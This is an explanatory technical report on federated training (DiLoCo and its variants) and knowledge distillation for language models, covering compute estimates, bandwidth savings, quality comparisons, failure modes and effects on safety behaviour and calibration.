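# Federated learning and knowledge distillation for cheaper language models: compute, energy, capability and safety

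## What federated learning and distillation are, and which cost each one cuts

Federated learning and knowledge distillation are two ways to train machine-learning models. In federated learning, several machines train one shared model, each on data that stays where it is, and they send one another only the changes they have made to the model. In knowledge distillation, a large trained model supplies the material from which a smaller model learns. Researchers at Google named both methods in the mid-2010s, for unrelated purposes. Federated learning was meant to keep personal data on people's phones, and distillation was meant to shrink a cumbersome model into one fit for wide use. The high cost of training and running language models has since brought the two together, but they cut different parts of that cost, as an ordinary training run shows.

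### How a language model is trained

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters (also known as weights), which are numbers, usually billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

The right answer is the token that comes next in the training text. The loss measures how far off the model was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained a model with 2.4 billion parameters in the conventional way and reached a loss of 2.326 on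 text outside its training data, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in ten every time.

The gradient shows how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Each training step uses a batch of text. A forward pass computes the probabilities and the loss, a backward pass computes the gradient, and an update moves all parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, at 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or roughly 235,000 steps.

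Training a large language model on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide each batch of data among many chips. In data-parallel training, the default arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its share of the batch. At every training step, the groups average their gradients so every copy gets the same update. The gradients they exchange contain one number for each model parameter.

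Fast links make that manageable. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives speeds of over 200 gigabits per second inside a cluster, but only hundreds of megabits per second between distant data centres. A home connection is far too slow. Epoch AI calculates that with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about eight days, and the full training run about 5,000 years.

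### The rule of thumb for compute

In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sets out. The backward pass takes about twice as much work again. For a model with N parameters and D tokens this gives

- training: about 6 × N × D operations
- running the model forward: about 2 × N × D operations

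*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the rule and states what it omits. N excludes the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the formula ignores the computation that grows with the length of the text being processed. By the paper's formula, this neglected computation equals 2N once the text's length in tokens is twelve times the model's width. For a width of 4,096, that is about 49,000 tokens, so the rule badly undercounts computation for very long documents. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) treats the 6 as a baseline within a typical range of 5 to 8. The rule remains in everyday use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for example, applies it with N as the number of *active* parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models because each token passes through only part of the network.

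Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.6 × 10¹³. Both formulas are proportional to N, so a model of any size has used as much arithmetic in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Popular models reach that point. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) assumes that running a language model typically costs significantly more than pre-training it. The gap in price is probably wider than the gap in arithmetic, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory.

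### Federated learning

The everyday example is the keyboard on a phone. A maker would like it to predict the next word from what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed to leave the text on the phones. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, the clients. Each client trains the model on its own text for a while and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates into a new shared model. Then the next round begins. (An update can still give away something about the text behind it, so the privacy is real but incomplete.)

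McMahan and colleagues used extra computation to reduce communication, and their reasoning still governs the method. Phones upload at a megabyte per second or less, and they take part only while charging and on wi-fi. But their processors are fast and their datasets small, so computation is "essentially free compared to communication costs". By letting each client do more work between rounds, the team needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with an exchange after every step.

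The same trade suits anyone whose chips are far apart. A client can also be a data centre, and *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted the procedure to that case, where privacy is no longer a main concern. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names two groups of likely users: very large firms that want to link distant sites, and communities that pool machines over the internet. The large firms' motive is often electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts are hard to find in one place, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run spread across a dozen sites that would still draw 10 gigawatts in total. Dong and colleagues reserve "federated" for work on privacy and use "decentralised training" when the aim is to gather hardware, but the core procedure is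 the same and one name can serve for both.

Federated learning reduces communication but does not save arithmetic. In an experiment by Douillard and colleagues, eight clients exchanged updates once every 500 steps, while a conventional run of the same length exchanged gradients at every step. This cut communication by a factor of 500. Both runs used the same amount of compute and data, and they reached nearly the same quality. Larger experiments suggest a small penalty. Using results from Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight hurts the model about as much as dividing its training compute by 1.5. A federated run may therefore need more arithmetic to reach equal quality. The finished model is also the same size as a conventionally trained one, so each answer takes the same amount of compute.

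### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that the probabilities a good model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information. A small model (the student) that trains on the probabilities of a large one (the teacher) learns which things resemble one another as well as which label is right. With language models, the student may instead train on text that the teacher wrote.

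Their first test used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network that made 146 errors had none of the large one's safeguards against overfitting. Even so, the distilled network came close to the large one's accuracy and needed less computation to run.

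The rule of thumb can be used to estimate the compute for distillation. Running the teacher forward over the distillation data takes 2 × N × D, where N is the teacher's parameter count, and training the student on the same tokens takes 6 × N × D, where N is the student's. The teacher's share is therefore larger whenever it has more than three times as many parameters as the student. This estimate excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

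Leaving out earlier training can make distillation's savings look enormous. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, by Wani, Page and colleagues at the hardware maker Lenovo (2026), reports that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training its ordinary counterpart. It compares 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations for the distillation with 1.7 × 10²⁴ for training Qwen3-8B from scratch. The first figure excludes both the teacher's training and the student's own earlier training. The student's name, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, indicates that it began as Qwen3-8B, in which case the 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations had already been used and distillation raised the student's total by about 0.05%. Adding skills to an existing model with so little compute is a real achievement, but it does not replace the training of that model.

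Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, observe that claims of savings usually leave out the resources used by the teacher. Each student's share of those resources shrinks as more students use the same teacher output. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that developers who need only one student and don't yet have a teacher should train the small model directly.

| Cost | Federated learning | Distillation |
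|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in training | Same, or somewhat more for equal quality | Can be less for the student, but the teacher's training and forward passes come on top |
| Communication between machines | Far less, often by a factor of hundreds | No direct change |
| Hardware in one place | Less at each site, same total or more | Less for the smaller student; the teacher still needs its own |
| Pooling of data | Unnecessary | No direct change; the student also needs the teacher's output |
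| Cost per answer | Same | Lower, roughly in proportion to the student's size |

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and safety training

Either method can be used at different stages of training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict tokens in a vast collection of general text. It accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in the examples above. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more selective set, such as questions with good answers, to turn the raw predictor into an assistant or a specialist. Wani and colleagues assume that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model uses 10 billion tokens, read three times, which takes about 1,200 times less arithmetic than its pre-training.

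Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to reduce harm. Developers show the model dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for refusing such requests while still helping with harmless ones. This training often comes late and is small compared with the training before it. A reviewer therefore learns little from the label "distilled" or "federated" alone, because it doesn't specify the stage of training. DiLoCo is mainly a pre-training method, whereas the DeepSeek student was distilled by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, so it started with whatever that model had already learned.

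### Safety behaviour and calibration

Safety behaviour means whether a model refuses the requests it should, whether it still refuses when someone rewords them to get round the refusal, and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Accuracy scores can miss changes in what a model refuses or how confident it is when wrong. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports average benchmark accuracy of 64.1% for models trained on loosely connected hardware and 64.4% for conventionally trained ones, but the two groups could still differ in either way.

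This could happen in distillation because the student learns from the teacher's behaviour on a particular set of inputs, and if that set contains no dangerous requests, it contains no refusals to imitate. Hinton and colleagues tested a harmless analogue by removing every 3 from the digits used to train the student. The student still recognised most threes, but it misread 133 of the 1,010 in the test set, mainly because it gave "3" much too low a probability on all inputs. Correcting that bias by hand reduced the errors on threes to 14. The student had partly learned a behaviour missing from the distillation data, but with the wrong level of confidence. The experiment doesn't show whether refusals would carry over as well.

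Busbridge and colleagues found that the more capable the teacher was, the more the student's probabilities differed from the teacher's. A student trained only on the teacher's finished text learns from the words the teacher chose, without information about how likely the next-best words were, so it may learn to sound confident on questions it cannot answer.

The natural comparison for a federated model is a model trained conventionally on the same data. The risk comes from the clients, because their data differ and the developer, who receives only updates, cannot screen the text behind them. If clients continue training a model after its safety training, their local training may unintentionally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Averaging separately trained copies could also shift the model's probabilities while leaving its first choice mostly unchanged. Accuracy would then hold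 steady while calibration drifted.

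## Training one model on machines that rarely communicate

Federated designs differ mainly in how long the clients train apart and in how they combine what they have learned.

### One round of training

A round with M clients and H local steps runs as follows.

1. A server sends the shared weights, θ, to every client.
2. Each client takes H ordinary training steps on its own data. Client m finishes with the weights θₘ.
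3. Each client works out its pseudo-gradient, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and sends it back.
4. The server averages the pseudo-gradients: Δ = (1/M) Σ Δₘ.
5. An outer optimiser uses Δ to change θ, and the next round starts.

The third step subtracts the new weights from the old ones because optimisers move weights *against* a gradient, so subtracting Δ from θ moves the shared model towards the clients' weights. Δ summarises H steps of movement, and Charles and colleagues point out that it is generally not the gradient of any function. The main reason for feeding it to an optimiser is that it works.

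Federated averaging, the 2016 method of McMahan and colleagues, has the simplest outer step. If client m holds nₘ of the n training examples, the new shared weights are

θ ← Σ (nₘ/n) θₘ

Each client updates its model by plain gradient descent, θₘ ← θₘ − γg, where g is the gradient on one batch and the learning rate γ sets the step size. When all clients hold equal amounts of data, the averaging formula is the same as θ ← θ − Δ.

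DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, changes both optimisers. The clients use AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which adjusts the step for each weight according to running averages of its past gradients. Each client keeps those averages from one round to the next and never sends them. The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries a velocity v over from earlier rounds:

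v ← μv + Δ
θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

μ sets how much of the old velocity is kept, and η is the outer learning rate. Charles and colleagues fix μ at 0.9 and try values of η from 0.2 to 1.0. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the equations reduce to plain averaging.

Most of this approach predates 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) traces periodic synchronisation to 1993 and the pairing of inner and outer optimisers to federated-learning papers from 2019 and 2021. DiLoCo adapted that pairing to language models.

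### What the outer momentum adds

If a weight has the shared value 1.00 and two clients finish the round at 0.90 and 0.94, their average pseudo-gradient is 0.08, and plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. With μ = 0.9, η = 0.6 and no velocity yet, DiLoCo sets it to about 0.91. If the average is 0.08 again in the second round, the weight falls by another 0.13 because the velocity has built up. If the average is −0.08 in the third round, the weight rises by less than 0.02. DiLoCo therefore amplifies movement that persists over several rounds and dampens a reversal that may be noise from one round's data.

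According to Douillard, Rush and colleagues, the 2023 experiments showed that this greatly improves the model compared with plain averaging. In a cleaner test, Charles and colleagues ran DiLoCo with a single client, so no copies needed combining and the only change from ordinary training was an outer momentum step every 30 steps. The single client reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at every size from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. So part of DiLoCo's good performance against ordinary training comes from a better optimiser rather than from federation, and anyone could use that optimiser inside one data centre.

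### How much bandwidth it saves

A model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending one copy over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. Charles and colleagues assume that a training step at this size takes 0.8 seconds of computation, so a client that sent a full copy after every step would spend nearly all its time waiting. If it synchronises every 500 steps, the transfer adds an average of 0.32 seconds per step, and the client spends about 71% of its time computing.

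This sum simplifies a good deal:

- It counts one copy travelling one way. The client must also receive the new weights, which don't exist until the others have reported, so the transfer time roughly doubles and the 71% falls to about 56%.
- It gives each client its own full-speed link. A server with eight clients has eight copies to take in.
- It leaves out delays on the line, competing traffic and the wait for the slowest client.
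- It assumes that training stops during the transfer, which newer designs avoid.
- The 0.8 seconds depends on how many chips the client has. A faster client finishes its 500 steps sooner and then spends a larger share of its time waiting.

Even so, the calculation is close to the results of a more careful simulation by Charles and colleagues. To keep chips computing half the time on a 10-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed links of about 105 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 0.5. To keep them computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 222 and DiLoCo needed 9.1. Larger models don't need proportionally faster links, because their steps take longer. For a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps, DiLoCo needed 0.7 gigabits per second to keep chips computing half the time.

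### Choosing the settings

Taking more local steps between synchronisations reduces traffic but gives the copies more time to diverge. Charles and colleagues tried synchronising every 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. Synchronising after every step gave the worst loss. Among the longer intervals, loss rose with the length of the interval, but it rose less for larger models, which is encouraging for training large models over slow links.

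However, their main comparisons with ordinary training all use 30 local steps. At 1 gigabit per second, the 10-billion-parameter model would then need 5.3 seconds of transfer for every 0.8 seconds of computing, leaving its chips idle 87% of the time. The most thorough evidence on quality therefore applies to data centres with links of several gigabits per second. Support for gaps as long as 500 steps comes from earlier, smaller experiments, so a team that plans around the 0.32-second figure should test 500-step gaps itself.

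The best outer learning rate rose with the number of local steps and the number of clients, but hardly depended on the size of the model, so a team can find it with less compute on a small one. Charles and colleagues found the rise surprising, since copies that have drifted further apart would seem to need a lower rate. The rate may rise because disagreeing pseudo-gradients partly cancel when the server averages them, and the smaller average then needs a larger multiplier.

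**Clients.** More clients bring more hardware but reduce the model's quality. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their runs, in which the loss is proportional to the number of clients raised to the power 0.0116. Each doubling of the number of clients therefore raises the loss by about 0.8%. If the hardware is in two places, there is little reason to divide it into eight clients.

**Batch size.** In ordinary training, too large a batch wastes data because the model takes fewer steps over the same text and learns less from it. DiLoCo tolerates much larger batches. According to the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted, the best total batch for a 10-billion-parameter model is 3.3 times as large with two clients as in ordinary training, and 4.6 times with four. Larger batches let more chips work at once and reduce the number of steps, and therefore of synchronisations. This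 explains how the paper can claim to cut communication by a factor of more than 100 with only 30 local steps.

Each client processes only part of the total batch, so its own batch can still be small. *Photon*, a system for federated pre-training that Sani and colleagues published in 2024, uses this to combine small client batches with high learning rates. Small batches make each client's gradients noisy, and a high learning rate would normally amplify the noise until training became unstable, but averaging over clients removes some of the noise. Small batches also take less memory, which suits clients with modest hardware.

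**Inner optimiser.** *MuLoCo* (Thérien et al., 2025) proposes replacing AdamW with a newer optimiser, Muon, which treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the size of its update in different directions. The inner optimiser matters more here than in ordinary training because it shapes the pseudo-gradient as well as the local steps. If a few directions dominate the change in every client's weights, they will dominate the average too. Muon also uses less memory on each client because it keeps one running average per weight, while AdamW keeps two.

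**Sending the model in pieces.** Plain DiLoCo leaves the network link idle for hundreds of steps, then synchronises all the weights at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into pieces and synchronises them at different times. Each piece is still sent once every H steps, so the total traffic is the same but the peak is far lower. The clients also keep training while a piece is being sent, and apply the result a few steps late. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that these short delays hardly affect quality.

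In the example above, the machines could send one of 100 pieces every five training steps. Each piece would take 1.6 seconds to send, the time of two training steps, so the chips would barely wait. The way the model is divided has little effect on quality. Douillard, Rush and colleagues first tried pieces made of whole layers, which made traffic uneven, and then switched to pieces of nearly equal size.

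**Sparse and coarse updates.** Clients can also send less at each synchronisation, as in *SparseLoCo* (Sarfi and colleagues, 2025). A sparse update contains only the largest entries of the pseudo-gradient, and quantisation stores each entry in fewer bits. Suppose clients send one entry in fifty, with 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position within a block of 4,096. The 20 gigabytes shrink to 0.35, and the transfer at 1 gigabit per second takes 2.8 seconds instead of 160. Each client usually keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next update, so small but steady changes are eventually sent. Storing the unsent changes takes memory, and they may no longer fit the shared model when they arrive. Most of these savings can be combined with synchronising less often and sending updates in pieces.

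### Letting clients run at their own speed

All the versions described so far keep the clients in step, so if one breaks down, the others wait. Decoupled DiLoCo, which a Google team published in April 2026, lets them train out of step. Each client is a separate group of chips that trains without pausing. A central program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors, holds the shared weights and collects one piece of the model at a time. It can proceed once a minimum number of clients have reported, and in most of the experiments that minimum was one. If time remains before the update is due, the syncer waits a little longer for more clients. A client that misses the exchange keeps training and applies the update later.

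Fast clients process more text between exchanges, so the syncer weights each client's contribution by the number of tokens it processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A client that has done half as many steps as another at the same batch size gets half the weight.

The short wait matters more than one might expect. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight clients with two generations of chips, the slowest of which trailed the fastest by 18%, and then added further random variation in speed. They tried three rules for the syncer:

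| Rule | Useful computing time | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight clients | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed after the first | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after the first, with a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Under the second rule, the syncer usually had only one client's work to merge. The chips were fully busy but trained a much worse model, so high utilisation is not evidence that a federated run is going well.

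Douillard's announcement of the system also reports two simulated comparisons with ordinary training. Across eight data centres, the system needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while ordinary training needed 198. Under frequent hardware failures, 88% of the system's training time was useful, compared with 27% for ordinary training.

The bandwidth ratio is about 236, consistent with the two orders of magnitude described in the paper. The experiments synchronise each piece once every 24 steps, which accounts for a factor of 24. Much of the rest probably comes from overlapping communication with computation, since a small piece has two whole steps to arrive, while in ordinary training the chips must wait for the gradients.

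The 27% comes from a simulation by Douillard, Rush and colleagues of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. Ordinary training, which halts for every failure, does useful work 27% of the time. Operators can also use *elastic* training, which drops the group of chips with the fault and continues on the rest, and this reaches 58%. The new system, with eight decoupled clients, reaches 88%. The announcement compares this with the 27%, but the 58% is a fairer baseline. With 150,000 chips, the advantage over elastic training shrinks to 98% against 88%. The team chose these chip counts arbitrarily and worked on thousands of real chips, reducing the batch to imitate each simulated loss.

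Independent clients also make it easier to borrow spare machines. In another test, the team began with four clients and at times added twelve more, keeping the total computation fixed. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time and ordinary training in 80%. With only one or two extra clients, ordinary training became slower than before, because reorganising the run took more time than the extra clients saved.

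Douillard reports that, in a real run, the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. This figure is the developer's own and measures only speed. A large speedup is to be expected, because conventional training would spend most of its time waiting for data over such links.

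### Quality at equal numbers of tokens

The best controlled comparison is the scaling study by Charles and colleagues. They trained models of nine sizes from scratch with both methods, using the same number of tokens for each method, and measured the loss on text held back from training. The largest model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. The table gives the loss for six of the sizes (lower is better).

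| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 client | 2 clients | 4 clients | 8 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

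With eight clients, the loss is 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at the smallest size and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. Based on the study's curve for ordinary training, the eight clients used more than twice the compute that ordinary training would have needed to reach the same loss at the smallest size, and about 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate that eight nodes need 1.5 times as much compute lies between the two.

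Two clients did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. The single-client runs are a better baseline for judging the effect of dividing the work, because they use the same outer momentum without dividing it. Compared with those runs, two clients did 0.3% worse at 2.4 billion parameters and were not measurably worse at 10 billion, while eight clients did 1.5% worse at 2.4 billion. Dividing the work never improved the model in these runs.

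The paper concludes that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, the data support this for every number of clients tested. For larger models, the fitted curves imply that DiLoCo with four clients should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters and lead by about 0.3% at 10 billion, but in the actual runs it was 0.27% behind at 4 billion and 0.29% behind at 10 billion. These gaps are small enough that slightly wrong settings could explain them, but they do not support the idea that the penalty for using many clients vanishes in very large models. The study has no eight-client runs above 2.4 billion parameters to test that idea further.

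Charles and colleagues tuned the baseline nearly as well as DiLoCo for models up to 2.4 billion parameters. For both methods, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and widened the search whenever the best value lay at its edge. DiLoCo also had an outer learning rate to tune, with five candidate values, which gave it more chances of a lucky result. At 4 and 10 billion parameters, they did no search for either method and took the settings from their fitted curves. The table has one figure per configuration and no measure of the variation between repeated runs, so a lead of 0.004 at 10 billion parameters is best read as a tie.

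Most of these runs used 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers now use for small models. Charles and colleagues found the same pattern without retuning at 80 and 320 tokens per parameter, with up to four clients, but even 320 is far below the roughly 4,500 used for Qwen3-8B.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared benchmark scores for larger training sets, using 5-billion-parameter models that each trained on a trillion tokens. Without failures, ordinary training averaged 70.1 on text and 58.7 on images, and eight decoupled clients averaged 69.8 and 58.8. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, the decoupled model scored 69.8 and 58.6. The two methods also gave similar results for mixture-of-experts models, although these train with a term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, and each client can balance only its own share of the tokens.

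After fine-tuning, the same models' averages hide larger differences on individual tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the ordinary model scored 21.4 and the two decoupled models scored 18.6 and 18.3. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the ordinary model scored 23.8 and the decoupled models scored 35.4 and 28.7. The paper takes these results as a sign that Decoupled DiLoCo does no harm after fine-tuning. The scores are evidently noisy, since the two decoupled models differ from each other by almost seven points in mathematics. Still, both scored about three points below the ordinary model on knowledge, and I would not rule out a real loss there without repeated runs.

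Acker and colleagues (2025) tried a version of DiLoCo on nanochat, a small open-source training project, and after pre-training their model was worse than one trained the ordinary way. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that fine-tuning did not close the gap, and conclude that the model has to be good enough by the end of pre-training. Most of the favourable results come from Google teams that have several authors in common and know the method's settings best.

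### How a run goes wrong

**The clients' models drift apart** a little with each local step, and averaging several good models can produce a poor one. An operator can detect this by testing the clients' copies just before a synchronisation and the shared model just after it. If the shared model is regularly worse than the copies, the gap between synchronisations is too long or the inner learning rate is too high.

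Another sign of how well the clients agree is the ratio of the averaged pseudo-gradient's length to the length of the individual ones. If eight pseudo-gradients have equal length, this ratio is 1 when they all point the same way and only 0.35 when they are at right angles to one another, so a fall towards 0.35 means that the clients agree less and less. Douillard, Rush and colleagues average the lengths and the directions separately, so that disagreement doesn't shrink the outer step. They found that this made training less sensitive to its settings and helped with larger numbers of clients. The ratio is still worth watching, because this method cannot make the clients agree.

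**The clients' data are dissimilar.** In the DiLoCo comparisons, the clients train on separate portions of the same text collection. Text from a hospital, a law firm and a software company would differ far more. Each client would pull the model towards its own material for H steps, and averaging would then undo part of what each had gained. The overall loss can look healthy while this happens, but loss measured separately on each client's kind of text would fall during local training and jump back up at each synchronisation. Synchronising more often helps but increases traffic.

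How clients are weighted in the average also matters. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of examples, so a client with 90% of the examples determines 90% of the average. DiLoCo weights clients equally, which gives a client with very little data as much influence as any other. Neither rule suits every purpose, and the good results on shared collections of text don't show which one organisations with private data should use.

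**Some clients are slow or absent.** In a synchronous run, this shows up as regular idle periods on the fast clients, whose chips keep drawing power while they wait. In an asynchronous run, clients don't wait for each other, so the problem shows up in the number of clients that contribute to each update. Clients that return after a failure have old weights and old optimiser averages, so Decoupled DiLoCo has them first copy an up-to-date state from another client if they were away for long. On shared hardware, other jobs may also compete for the machines and the network when a synchronisation is due. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of synchronisation in such fleets as a separate scheduling problem.

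**A client runs out of memory.** Communicating rarely does not shrink the model, and every client needs room for all of it. In a common arrangement, training with AdamW takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs 160 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. The client must also store the weights from the start of the round to compute its pseudo-gradient, but these can sit in ordinary memory rather than on the chip because they are needed only once a round.

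A client without enough memory usually fails immediately with an error that is easy to diagnose. Reducing the batch size saves only the memory used for intermediate results. The client can instead divide the model among several chips, but those chips then need fast links to one another, which is why a "client" in the large experiments is a whole cluster. Fine-tuning only an adapter, a small set of added weights, takes much less memory. In pre-training, the memory of the smallest client limits the size of the model, which is a serious constraint for open runs over the internet, where many of the machines belong to volunteers.

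## Training a student model from a teacher

Distillation changes what a model learns from without changing the hardware. The student can learn from the teacher's token probabilities, from text the teacher has written, or from the teacher's score for each token the student writes. The choice of signal determines how much access to the teacher a developer needs and which mistakes the student is prone to make.

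### The order of work

1. The developer chooses a teacher, a set of prompts and a signal. Gaps in the prompts can become gaps in the student.
2. The teacher answers the prompts, or reads text that already exists, and the developer stores its answers or probabilities. In on-policy distillation this happens during training, because the student has to write something before the teacher can score it.
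3. The developer throws out bad answers.
4. The student trains on what is left.
5. The developer tests the student against the teacher, and against a model of the student's size that trained without one.

Filtering can be strict. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes filtering reasoning examples written by an earlier model, QwQ-32B. The team first removed questions whose answers were hard to check and questions that another model could answer without reasoning. It then removed answers that were wrong, repeated themselves, showed signs of guessing, mixed languages, contradicted their own summary or looked too much like the validation questions. This kind of filter is less useful in on-policy distillation, because the student's bad answers are the ones that most need a score.

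The last step needs a comparison with the teacher, to measure what the student lost, and one with an undistilled model of the same design, to measure what the teacher contributed. Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, point out that the student and the undistilled model take the same resources to run. The extra resources used for distillation are therefore worthwhile only if they make the student better.

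Mistakes in handling the teacher are easy to miss. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of hidden behaviours in distilled models, the researchers saved a teacher with weight names that their loading software didn't recognise, and the software silently filled the missing weights with random numbers. They discarded that run and afterwards rejected any teacher with missing weights. They also tested each teacher's behaviour before training a student on it.

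### Logit distillation

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, z. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature, τ, is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. Hinton and colleagues raised it because a confident teacher can give the wrong digits probabilities of one in a million or less, which are too small to affect the loss much, even when they are informative.

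Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root (0.84, 0.45 and 0.32) and divides by their sum, which gives about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order stays the same, but the second token is now more than half as probable as the first, up from less than a third.

The student's loss usually combines the teacher's probabilities with the correct token, y. In the form that Lambert and Luccioni use, with p for the teacher's distribution and q for the student's, it is

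L = −α log q(y) + (1 − α) τ² KL(p_τ ‖ q_τ)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

The subscript τ marks distributions softened by the temperature. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The mixing weight α sets how much the correct token counts. The factor τ² compensates for softening, which shrinks the gradient from the teacher's part by about the same factor. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two parts.

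If the student gives the same three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token is correct, the first part of the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. At temperature 2, the student's probabilities soften to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Their divergence from the teacher's is 0.025, and multiplying it by τ², which is 4, gives 0.10. With α at 0.5, the total loss is 0.40.

Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much smaller weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's probabilities. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the smaller models on the teacher's probabilities alone. The best temperature depends on the student. In the digit experiments, networks with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but networks with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, probably because they were too small to also learn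 the teacher's probabilities for the least likely classes.

Those networks chose among ten digits, whereas a language model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more, so a high temperature affects it differently. Suppose the teacher gives 99% of its probability to three tokens and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 100,000 others. At temperature 2, the others together receive 95% of the probability. An even spread is the worst case, but it shows why settings from image classifiers don't carry over. Lambert and Luccioni use a temperature of 1 by default.

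Storage is the main practical difficulty. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. At 2 bytes per probability, a full record of the teacher's probabilities takes 304 kilobytes for every token of training text, or 304 terabytes for a billion tokens. The developer can avoid storing them by running the teacher alongside the student. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) notes that both models must then fit in memory and the teacher must run again at every step.

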